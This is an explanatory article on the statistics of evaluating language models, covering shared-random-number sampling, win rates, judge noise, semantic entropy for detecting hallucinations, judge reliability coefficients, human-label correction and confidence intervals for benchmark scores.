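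Pairing normally doesn't reduce answer variance because each model draws its own random numbers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) remove part of this variance by using the same random numbers for both models. At each position, the software gives every token in the vocabulary a random number, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each model still produces its answers with their usual probabilities, but two identical models would write identical texts, and two similar models will often pick the same token.

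Suppose each model can write only a good note or a poor one, and the choice depends on a single token. Model A writes the good note 60% of the time and model B 70%. With shared random numbers, every draw that gives A the good note also gives it to B.

| Outcome | Separate random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Only B's note is good | 28% | 10% |
| Only A's note is good | 18% | 0% |
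| Both good or both poor | 54% | 90% |
| B's average lead | 10 points | 10 points |
| Variance of the difference | 0.45 | 0.09 |

B's average lead is the same, but its variance is one fifth as large. In general, sharing reduces the lead's variance by twice the covariance it creates between the two models' scores.

The savings were smaller on real benchmarks. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with one and three billion parameters on computer science questions from MMLU, which has an answer key. Sharing random numbers made the comparison equally accurate with 40% fewer samples. The saving reached 75% for the most similar models, but there was no saving for very different ones.

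In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested shared random numbers on open-ended prompts, with a judge scoring answers from 1 to 10. They compared a small Qwen model with three versions of it saved during further training. Sharing random numbers lowered the standard error to 83–88% of its value under independent sampling, so the same precision would take 23% to 32% fewer answers. Long answers probably gain less because sharing random numbers has little effect once the two texts have diverged.

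A stronger method in the same paper couples whole answers. It draws an answer from the original model and reuses it for the trained model with probability p_new/p_old, capped at 1, where p_new and p_old are the trained and original models' probabilities of producing that answer. Otherwise, it draws another answer from the texts that the trained model is more likely to produce than the original. Each model's distribution of answers stays the same, but exact matches become more common, and the standard error fell to between 72% and 77%. Two identical answers have a difference of zero whatever score the judge would give them, so the evaluator can skip some judge calls. Zhang and colleagues reuse the first score for each answer, so their standard errors leave out judge noise.

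Both methods require access to token probabilities or to the sampling software. Sharing random numbers also requires the models to have the same vocabulary, so it suits a developer comparing versions of one model better than a customer comparing two companies' services.

### Which win rate should a user want?

Sharing random numbers between the models doesn't change the average gap in scores, but it can change the win rate. In the example above, B wins 28% of comparisons with separate random numbers and 10% with shared ones, because most of the wins become ties.

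This can change a ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. Three models give the good answer with these probabilities:

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Average | Win rate, separate | Win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

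Model 1 ranks last when the models use separate random numbers and first when they share them. More data would not remove this difference, because the two win rates are different quantities. The paper therefore suggests that an apparent advantage under independent sampling may not be genuine.

In this example, though, the disagreement comes from giving no credit for ties. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods rank the models in the order 1, 3, 2, by their average chance of a good answer. Half credit doesn't always remove the disagreement when answers have more than two levels of quality. Suppose three equally likely draws give model A scores of 7, 8 and 9 and model B scores of 8, 9 and 7. The averages are equal, and each model wins equally often when the draws are independent, but B wins two times out of three when the draws are shared.

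The difference also appeared with a real judge, when Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare six Llama models on 500 questions from Chatbot Arena, ten times each. Under independent sampling, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3% and shared first place. With shared random numbers, ties between these two models rose by 24%, their win rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the original ranked first.

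Chatbot services sample their answers separately, so the independent win rate describes what someone comparing two of them side by side would see. Someone who will use only one of them probably cares more about average quality, which coupling doesn't change. The win rate under coupling, where both models use the same random numbers, suits a developer who wants to know how often compressing a model makes a particular answer worse. For a published ranking, independent sampling with half credit for ties is easier to interpret, and a report that uses coupling should say so next to the win rate.

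### Published gains and the noise floor

Anand compared the gains that papers report with the smallest differences their benchmarks can detect. Anand recovered 157 usable improvements from 227 papers that compared systems using a judge. Sixty used a numerical scale that could be converted to 0–5, and 53 were win rates. Anand left out the other 44 because their scales could not be converted reliably.

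The median of the 60 numerical gains was 0.28 points, and the middle half ran from 0.13 to 0.63. With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of prompts, the measured floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Only MT-Bench appeared often enough for a direct comparison. Its 17 gains had a median of 0.17 points, and all were below its floor of 0.54.

Anand's floor is 1.96 standard errors, so requiring 80% power would raise it. But the floor also includes the variance from choosing a judge at random from a panel of nine, one of which is a deliberately weak model. A gain below the floor might therefore disappear with a different judge, even if it would reappear in a rerun with the same one. Anand's variance estimates imply that disagreement between judges accounts for over three-quarters of the variance behind the MT-Bench floor. Leaving it out would lower the floor to about 0.25 points, which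 is still above the median gain, though some of the 17 might then exceed it.

The other numerical gains are harder to assess because most came from benchmarks that Anand didn't measure. Of all 60 numerical gains, 60% to 73% fall below the floors for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a share that Anand calls an upper bound. Papers that use a benchmark's own judging instructions should also have somewhat lower floors than Anand found with a general rubric. On matched MT-Bench data, changing the instructions, scale and reference answers lowered the floor from 0.61 to 0.56 points at 30 prompts.

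The median of the 53 win-rate gains was 7.0 percentage points. With one judge and both answer orders, the floor was 10.1 points at Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 9.8 at AlpacaEval 2's 805, and 37 of the gains (70%) fell below it. With two judges, the floors dropped to 7.5 and 7.1 points, and 27 gains (51%) still fell below them. The floors come from Anand's own prompts, judges and baseline, not from the evaluations in those papers.

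Anand attributes the result to measuring small effects over a few hundred prompts. But going from 500 to 805 prompts hardly lowers the floor, and the published estimates imply that disagreement between judges would keep the floor at about 9.2 points even with unlimited prompts. The estimate of that disagreement is uncertain because it comes from four judges and 11 systems. It was less than a third as large in the half of the experiment where the tested model's answer always came first. With that smaller estimate, the floor for 500 prompts would be about 6.6 points, just under the median gain, so the 70% figure could be much too high.

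A gain below the floor may still be real. When Anand compared separate sets of answers from the same system, the standard test reported a false difference in only 2.5% of cases, so the main weakness was missing real differences. Resampling only the prompts hides part of this weakness because it leaves out the disagreement between judges, and Anand found that the resulting intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points on average, and a single judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

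## Can consistency stand in for a correct answer?

Some researchers count an answer as probably right if the model gives it every time they ask. This method needs no reference answer, and it works fairly well on factual questions that have one right answer. However, it misses errors that the model repeats, and it penalises variety when a question has several good answers. A judge that always gives the same scores can also repeat its errors, and the only direct check is to have people score some of the answers.

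### Agreement between answers as a score

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model's answers will agree on facts it has learned, while invented details will change from one answer to the next. The model first writes a passage at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. For each sentence in the first passage, a language model judges whether each of the other 20 passages supports it. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. For example, a sentence stating a person's birthplace scores 0.75 if it gets 15 noes and 5 yeses.

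The test set was 238 Wikipedia-style articles by GPT-3, in which human annotators had marked 73% of the sentences as at least partly false. The researchers lowered the threshold for flagging a sentence step by step and averaged the share of flagged sentences that were false. The average was 93.4%, compared with 73.0% for flagging at random. On the harder task of finding entirely invented sentences in articles that also contained some truth, the method scored 53.2% and random flagging 29.7%. A reference still helped on this task, raising the score to 65.3% when the checker compared each sentence with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples.

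Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduced agreement to one number per question. The model answers the question ten times, and a second model checks whether the answers imply each other. Two answers that do, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", go into the same group. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over the groups. (The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but simple counting works about as well.) Suppose a model names the year in which a bridge opened ten times:

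| Group | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| 1965 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1968 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. Without the grouping, ten differently worded sentences would also give 2.30, even though seven of them name the same year.

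Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on question sets with answer keys. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. This statistic is called the AUROC, and guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC averaged 0.790 with grouping and 0.691 without, across 30 combinations of model and task.

Grouping sometimes fails. For a question about a launch date, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups and so treated the model as uncertain. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that such missed matches inflate the entropy, particularly for short trivia answers. It also notes that the method requires ten times the usual generation, plus a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of answers.

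### Errors that repeat

If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times. The entropy is then zero, as it would be if all ten answers were right. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method is not meant to catch such errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how poorly semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing. The low figures follow largely from the definition, because the researchers selected errors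 on which all the samples agreed.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed level or rose slightly. Checks based on agreement therefore missed a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes. All nine models are small or old by current standards, so the trend may not hold for today's best models.

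TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each and found a mean entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups overlap so much that the AUROC was only 0.58.

Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used this by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. They define total uncertainty as one minus the average similarity between the model's answers and the others'. Suppose a model gives the same wrong date every time, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to those of four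 other models. Its disagreement with itself is 0, but its total uncertainty is 0.6.

Comparing answers across models does not require more samples. Two answers from each of five models gave better results than ten answers from one, with AUROC gains of 0.13 to 0.15 on the three tasks that benefited most. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding other models' answers raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even an AUROC of 0.70 leaves many errors undetected, and models trained on similar data may give the same wrong answer. Hamidieh and colleagues also found that the method works best on tasks with a single correct answer and poorly on summaries, which can be good in many different ways.

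### Questions with many good answers

Suppose the prompt is "Name an animal that lives in the desert", and a model names a camel, a scorpion, a fennec fox and a rattlesnake equally often. Every answer is right, but the semantic entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. That is higher than the 0.80 for the bridge, where at least three of the ten answers were wrong.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer, the second has several, and the third leaves out information needed to answer it. The study scored each uncertainty measure by how well it separated bad answers from good ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several.

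The models behind this average differ widely. For Llama-3.3-70B, the score fell from 0.743 to 0.237, while for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B it rose slightly, from 0.611 to 0.640. The paper suggests that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and so keeps giving it, while a larger one switches between several. If that is right, agreement becomes a worse guide as models improve. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.6, fits this explanation. A measure based on the similarity between its answers fell from 0.623 to 0.180, and counting the groups of answers did no better than chance.

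On the third kind of question, agreement was misleading in the opposite direction. The models' responses almost never included a request for the missing information. They usually followed one interpretation consistently, so uncertainty looked low even though the right answer couldn't be known without that information.

Researchers have also used semantic entropy to score creative work, where higher values count as better. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) had models solve practical problems with everyday objects. At each step they sampled ten possible continuations and computed the semantic entropy, treating a high value as a sign of a wide range of ideas. For 50 problems, three people compared the models' solutions and chose the one with the greater range. Semantic entropy agreed with their majority choice with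 a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.34 to 0.49 for the other measures of variety. A separate panel of judge models assessed whether the solutions would work, since varied ideas can still be useless.

Semantic entropy is therefore a poor guide to the expected score of the note to the neighbour. Ten notes that range from a friendly offer to talk to a formal complaint might all deserve an 8, while ten nearly identical notes might all deserve a 5. Agreement is evidence of correctness when the question is clear and has one right answer, and the model has not learned a misconception about it.

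Parts of an open-ended answer can meet these conditions even if the whole does not. In a three-day plan for Lisbon, the choice of museums is a matter of taste, but their opening hours are facts. Farquhar and colleagues used this approach on biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people. Software split the text into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, wrote questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. Disagreement among these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true. An evaluator could check the facts in a travel plan this way and leave its overall quality to a judge.

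### Repeatable judges can be wrong

A judge that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly repeatable but useless. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two judges and found that the more repeatable one was further from human opinion. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the two judges, both open models, scored it three times with the same rubric.

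| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The 95% intervals for the two correlations overlap widely, so the data don't show that Qwen ranks answers better than LLaMA. The intervals for average distance from the human scores don't overlap, so Qwen's scores were closer. Two judges are too few to show that repeatability and accuracy usually conflict, and GPT-2's answers are far weaker than those evaluators score today. But the experiment does show that a judge's scores can be almost perfectly repeatable and still be 23 points too high on average. On the writing questions, where an answer key would help least, the correlations with human scores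 were only 0.156 and 0.132. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with the human scores, as can happen when judges share biases.

A detailed rubric can make scores more stable without making them more valid. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took medical answers and inserted one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason not to give a drug. They scored both versions with the published rubrics of three medical benchmarks. The scores often stayed the same because no rubric question covered the error. In one illustration, the score did not change when the dose was a hundred times too high.

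Checklist questions about specific facts accounted for most of the checklist's ability to distinguish correct answers from false ones. More judge calls cannot catch an error that no question covers. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false medical answers, removing such questions from a set of detailed rubrics raised the share of hard pairs with tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

### Reliability coefficients that describe the answers

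Evaluators have begun to borrow statistics from classical test theory, the mathematics behind school and psychological tests. One of them, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient or KR-20, measures how well the yes/no questions on a checklist agree with each other. It is tempting because it needs only one run of the judge and no human labels:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of questions on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers that pass question j, and s² is the variance of the total scores.

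Louis Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers out of prepared sentences, so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist questions was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its replies were usable. It got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. The KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have had about the same low KR-20, so the figure should not be read as the judge's reliability.

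The formula explains why. In the correct verdicts, each question passes about 55% of the time, so the ten terms pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) add up to about 2.47, and the variance of the total scores is about 4.67. The coefficient is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52, and this calculation doesn't use the judge's mistakes. The near-perfect match is partly luck, since the same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered the coefficient to 0.47. But in simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

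To learn about the judge, an evaluator needs either correct labels or variation in the judging, such as different wordings of its instructions. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects. Haiku wrongly accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and wrongly rejected 0.1% of the points that were there. Five of the 130 checklist questions accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an evaluator would know which questions to rewrite. Evaluators should report any reliability coefficient with the spread of the answers and, where possible, with the coefficient's value on the correct labels.

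These error rates can also correct a pass rate. If the judge accepts a share q of all points, the true share is

p = (q − false accept rate) / (1 − false reject rate − false accept rate)

Haiku accepted about 59.7% of the points. The formula gives (0.597 − 0.104)/(1 − 0.001 − 0.104), or 55.1%, which matches the correct labels because the error rates come from the same answers. On new answers the rates would be less certain. The 95% interval for the false acceptance rate runs from 5.5% to 15.5%, and the formula gives 57% and 52% at those two values.

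### Correcting a large judged sample with a small human one

For scores on a scale, evaluators can use prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends for comparing two models. To correct a single model's mean, the evaluator subtracts the judge's score from the human score for each output in a small random sample, then adds the average difference to the judge's mean for the large sample.

Suppose the judge scores N answers, and both the judge and a person score n others. Let σ_J² be the variance of the judge's scores and σ_D² the variance of the human-minus-judge differences. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

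Var(corrected mean) = σ_J²/N + σ_D²/n

In this invented example, a judge gives 1,000 answers a mean score of 7.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. On another 100 answers, the judge's mean is 7.5 and the human mean is 6.9. The human scores average 0.6 lower, so the corrected mean is 7.4 − 0.6, or 6.8. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the corrected mean has a variance of 2.25/1,000 + 1.44/100, or 0.0167, and a standard error of 0.13.

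| Method | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 answers | 7.40 | 0.05 |
| People alone, 100 answers | 6.90 | 0.16 |
| Judge with human correction | 6.80 | 0.13 |
| Correction with the best weight | 6.83 | 0.12 |

The judge alone has the smallest standard error, but its 95% interval, from 7.3 to 7.5, misses the corrected value completely.

The last row multiplies every judge score by a weight before applying the correction, so that a poor judge has less influence. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1.6, the figures above imply a correlation of 0.70 between human and judge scores, and the best weight is 0.68. In general, the variance with the best weight is

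(σ_H²/n) × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

where σ_H² is the variance of the human scores and ρ is the correlation. With the correction, 100 human scores are as informative as about 154 would be without a judge, and the best weight raises this to about 181. More judge scores would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would only fall from 0.119 to 0.114.

The answers that humans score must be a random sample of the answers whose mean score the evaluator wants to know. A correction measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's. For example, a judge that favours long answers will overrate a wordy model more than a brief one.

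The correction can remove a judge's bias but can't fix a weak correlation with human scores, and Tiwari's judges have both faults. The published intervals for their average excess over human scores imply that the differences had a standard deviation of about 24 points for LLaMA and 22 for Qwen. With 100 human-scored answers, the correction would have a standard error of 2.4 points for LLaMA and 2.2 for Qwen. LLaMA's much larger bias would no longer matter, because subtracting an average removes a large bias as easily as a small one. But the judges' squared correlations with human scores are only 0.08 and 0.12, so even with the best weight, neither judge could replace more than about an eighth of the human scores. Both values are below 0.2, the level under which Arawjo advises against using a judge at all.

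### How much human work a judge can save

With unlimited judge scores and the best weight, the variance is σ_H²(1 − ρ²)/n, so a judge can save at most a share ρ² of the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for answers marked right or wrong, no method of correction can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

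An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90 of those 100 answers. The evaluator's best case is that the judge's ten mistakes are all of the same kind. Say it rejects all ten wrong answers and also ten right ones. The 80 answers it accepts are then all right and need no human check. But half of the 20 it rejects are right, so its verdict on those is no more accurate than a coin toss.

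Without the judge, the variance of a single label is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With the judge, only the rejected fifth of answers contributes, and each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, so the result is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The evaluator therefore needs 56% as many human labels, a saving of 44%. If the model and the judge were both 99% accurate, the saving would be 49%, and it never passes 50%. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments.

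This limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than any available judge. A judge that is more accurate than the tested model can save more labeling, so evaluators can still use a strong judge to screen much weaker models. The result assumes that a correct label exists. A condolence letter has none, so a human rating has to take its place, and the saving again depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings.

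Choosing carefully which answers people label can also save human work. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, derived a bound on the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's agreement with people. They also tested seven ways of selecting the answers to label, and the estimates of agreement were up to 41% more precise than with random selection. A sample chosen this way may contain too many unusual answers, so an evaluator would have to reweight it before using it to correct a mean.

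### When the human raters disagree

Human scorers also often disagree about the same answer. In Manakul and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators sorted 201 sentences into accurate, partly false and entirely false, and they sometimes disagreed even though they could check the factual claims. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.595, and it rose to 0.748 when the two false categories were combined.

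Medical training does not remove the problem. Farrow and colleagues asked 12 clinical reviewers whether inserted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, with two reviewers judging each of 117 pairs of answers. The reviewers said yes 80.3% of the time, and the two agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. If each had said yes at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 68.4%. Agreement may have been this close to chance partly because the researchers designed all of the errors to be serious. Tiwari's nine raters, by contrast, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is unusually high for scores that include writing.

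Disagreement between raters can bias the correction or add noise to it. If one person scores the whole human sample and is half a point stricter than most people, the corrected mean will be half a point too low, and the standard error will not reflect this bias. Dividing the answers at random among several raters turns most of the bias into noise that the formula can measure.

That noise is part of σ_D², which was 1.44 in the example above. Suppose 0.64 of it comes from differences between raters. If an evaluator can pay for 200 ratings, having two people score each of 100 answers lowers σ_D² to 1.12 and gives a standard error of 0.116. Having one person score each of 200 answers gives a standard error of 0.097. As with prompts and repeated answers, it is better to spread the ratings over more answers. A few answers still need two or more ratings so the evaluator can tell disagreement between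 people from disagreement between people and the judge.

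## What should be reported: the average, the spread or the worst answer?

Most evaluations should report the average score, an interval around it and a statement of what the interval covers. If a single bad answer can do harm, the report should also include a measure of the worst answers. This measure requires more answers per prompt than an average does and is more sensitive to judge noise.

### An interval from several answers per prompt

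In the earlier four-prompt table, the three answers to each prompt average 7 for the note to a neighbour, 9 for the blue sky, 5 for the poem and 7 for the Lisbon plan. Treating all 12 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.55 and a 95% interval from 5.8 to 8.2, which is too narrow if the prompts represent a larger population. Miller's method uses only the prompt averages and gives the standard error calculated earlier, 0.82. With only four averages, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the mean, from 4.4 to 9.6.

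*scBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents analyze gene activity in single cells, uses this method. Each model attempts each of 394 tasks three times, and the interval comes from the 394 task averages. An automatic grader marks the results, but the calculation would be the same with a judge.

Another method is the bootstrap, which resamples the data. The software draws four prompts at random from the four, with replacement, so the same prompt can appear more than once. Each chosen prompt brings all three of its answers. If the software draws the poem twice, the blue sky once and Lisbon once, the mean is (5 + 5 + 9 + 7)/4, or 6.5. Normally the software repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. Here there are only 256 possible draws, so we can count them all:

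| Mean of the draw | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of draws | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |

Cutting 2.5% of the draws from each end leaves an interval from 5.5 to 8.5. That is much narrower than the other method's interval of 4.4 to 9.6, although both methods keep each prompt's answers together. The bootstrap treats the four prompts as if they were the whole population, and four prompts are too few to show how much others might differ. With 80 prompts, the two methods would give nearly the same interval.

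Prompts can also come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once the calculation allowed for questions sharing a passage. An evaluator should resample whole passages on DROP and keep the two turns of each question together on MT-Bench.

### Five ways to resample

In July 2026, Indeed compared five bootstrap schemes on simulated data. The simulated model chose one of four labels and was right 70% of the time. The company ran 2,000 simulated evaluations for each setting and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true 70%. These are the results for 200 prompts, with five answers per prompt except in the first row:

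| What the software resamples | Intervals containing 70% | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a single answer each | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Whole prompts with all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Prompts, then one of the five answers | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Prompts, then five random draws from the five answers | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Prompts, using the most common of the five labels | 0% | 8.9 points |

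Resampling whole prompts gave the narrowest intervals and the right coverage. Picking one of the five answers gives intervals as wide as those from a single-answer evaluation, even though the reported score averages five. Redrawing the answers within each prompt counts answer variance twice, because the prompt averages already contain it. In the four-prompt table, this redrawing would raise the variance of the resampled means from 0.50 to 0.61.

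Scoring only the most common label measures the accuracy of a majority vote, which is higher than that of a single answer, as in the earlier example of judge votes. This is the right measure only if the product takes a majority vote. Similarly, keeping only the best of five letters per prompt measures a product that writes five letters and sends the best one.

The simulated prompts hardly differed in difficulty, so the schemes differ more here than they would on most benchmarks. The simulation also used known labels and no judge. An ordinary formula applied to the prompt averages did as well as the best bootstrap, with 94.7% coverage and intervals of the same width. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, but Indeed prefers it because the same code works for statistics that have no simple formula, which include most measures of the worst answers.

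### Small sets of prompts

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals on simulated pass/fail benchmarks with 3 to 100 prompts. The usual formula for these intervals relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. At 100 prompts, the usual 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small sets.

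The formula fails most clearly when a model passes every prompt. If it passes 20 out of 20, the estimated variance is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. For 20 passes out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every pass rate as equally likely gives almost the same range.

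Intervals from Indeed's whole-prompt bootstrap contained the true value 94.8% of the time at 100 prompts, which seems to contradict this, but the result comes from a simulated model whose true accuracy was always 70%. Bowyer and colleagues let the true rate fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the usual formula does worst near the ends of that range. Judged scores can have the same problem when they bunch near the top of the scale, as Gemini's scores for its own MT-Bench answers did.

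The Wilson interval needs one pass/fail result per prompt. Bowyer and colleagues also tested prompts that came in groups, as repeated answers to the same prompt do. On small sets, Miller's correction for groups still gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals with the right coverage.

### What the interval covers

An interval can describe performance on the exact prompts in the benchmark or on similar prompts in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST (AI 800-3), calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. In the four-prompt table, the standard error for the exact prompts is 0.41, which gives an interval of roughly 6 to 8, compared with 4.4 to 9.6 for similar prompts in general. Two models can therefore differ significantly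 on the benchmark without differing significantly on similar prompts in general.

NIST also tested generalized linear mixed models on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks with answer keys. For pass/fail results, a mixed model typically predicts the odds of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but they depend on more assumptions.

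The method also separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. A group of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. On the penguin task, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the fallacies task, but their results varied more between questions. Repeated answers would therefore improve precision more on the fallacies task. The additive model that Zhu and colleagues used on MT-Bench separates variation in a similar way for judged scores on a scale.

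Neither of NIST's two measures includes the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing used Chatbot Arena comparisons to test how often ordinary confidence intervals from one judge, with one wording of its instructions, contained the average over three judges and five wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000.

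More data made coverage worse because the interval shrank around the average for one judge and one wording, which differs from the average of all 15 combinations. A rough calculation reproduces the pattern, assuming that each comparison scores 0 or 1, the average is 0.39, and the combinations' averages have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The standard error from sampling is 4.9 points for 100 comparisons and 1.1 for 2,000, so the variation between combinations hardly matters at 100 comparisons but exceeds the sampling error at 2,000. Coverage would be about 94% at 100 comparisons, 78% at 2,000 and 49% at 10,000. If the evaluator cares only about that judge and wording, the ordinary interval is correct at every sample size.

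This table shows which changes each kind of interval allows for. All of them include judge noise, provided the judge scores every answer afresh.

| Source of the interval | Other answers | Other prompts | Other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stored answers again | no | no | no |
| Variation between answers to the same prompt | yes | no | no |
| Variation between prompt averages | yes | yes | no |
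| Variation between prompt averages and between judges | yes | yes | yes |

Several agent benchmarks publish confidence intervals that account only for variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which Messing quotes, warns that resampling only the attempts at each problem "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". On the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's intervals, which also account for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, overlapped for all 16 pairs.

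### When the average is the wrong summary

Suppose one model writes ten notes to the neighbour that all score 7, and another writes eight that score 8 and two that score 3. Both average 7. A company that sends thousands of routine letters might not mind which model it uses, but someone who asks for a single note has a one in five chance of getting a 3 from the second model. The standard deviation is 0 for the first model and 2.1 for the second, but it doesn't show whether the unusual answers are good or bad. The share of answers below a stated score, here 20% below 5 for the second model, is easier to act on.

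The average suits cases where good answers can make up for bad ones. In medicine they often can't. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* points out that one wrong answer can outweigh dozens of correct ones. If users generate several drafts and keep the one they like most, the best of several answers describes their experience better than the average does.

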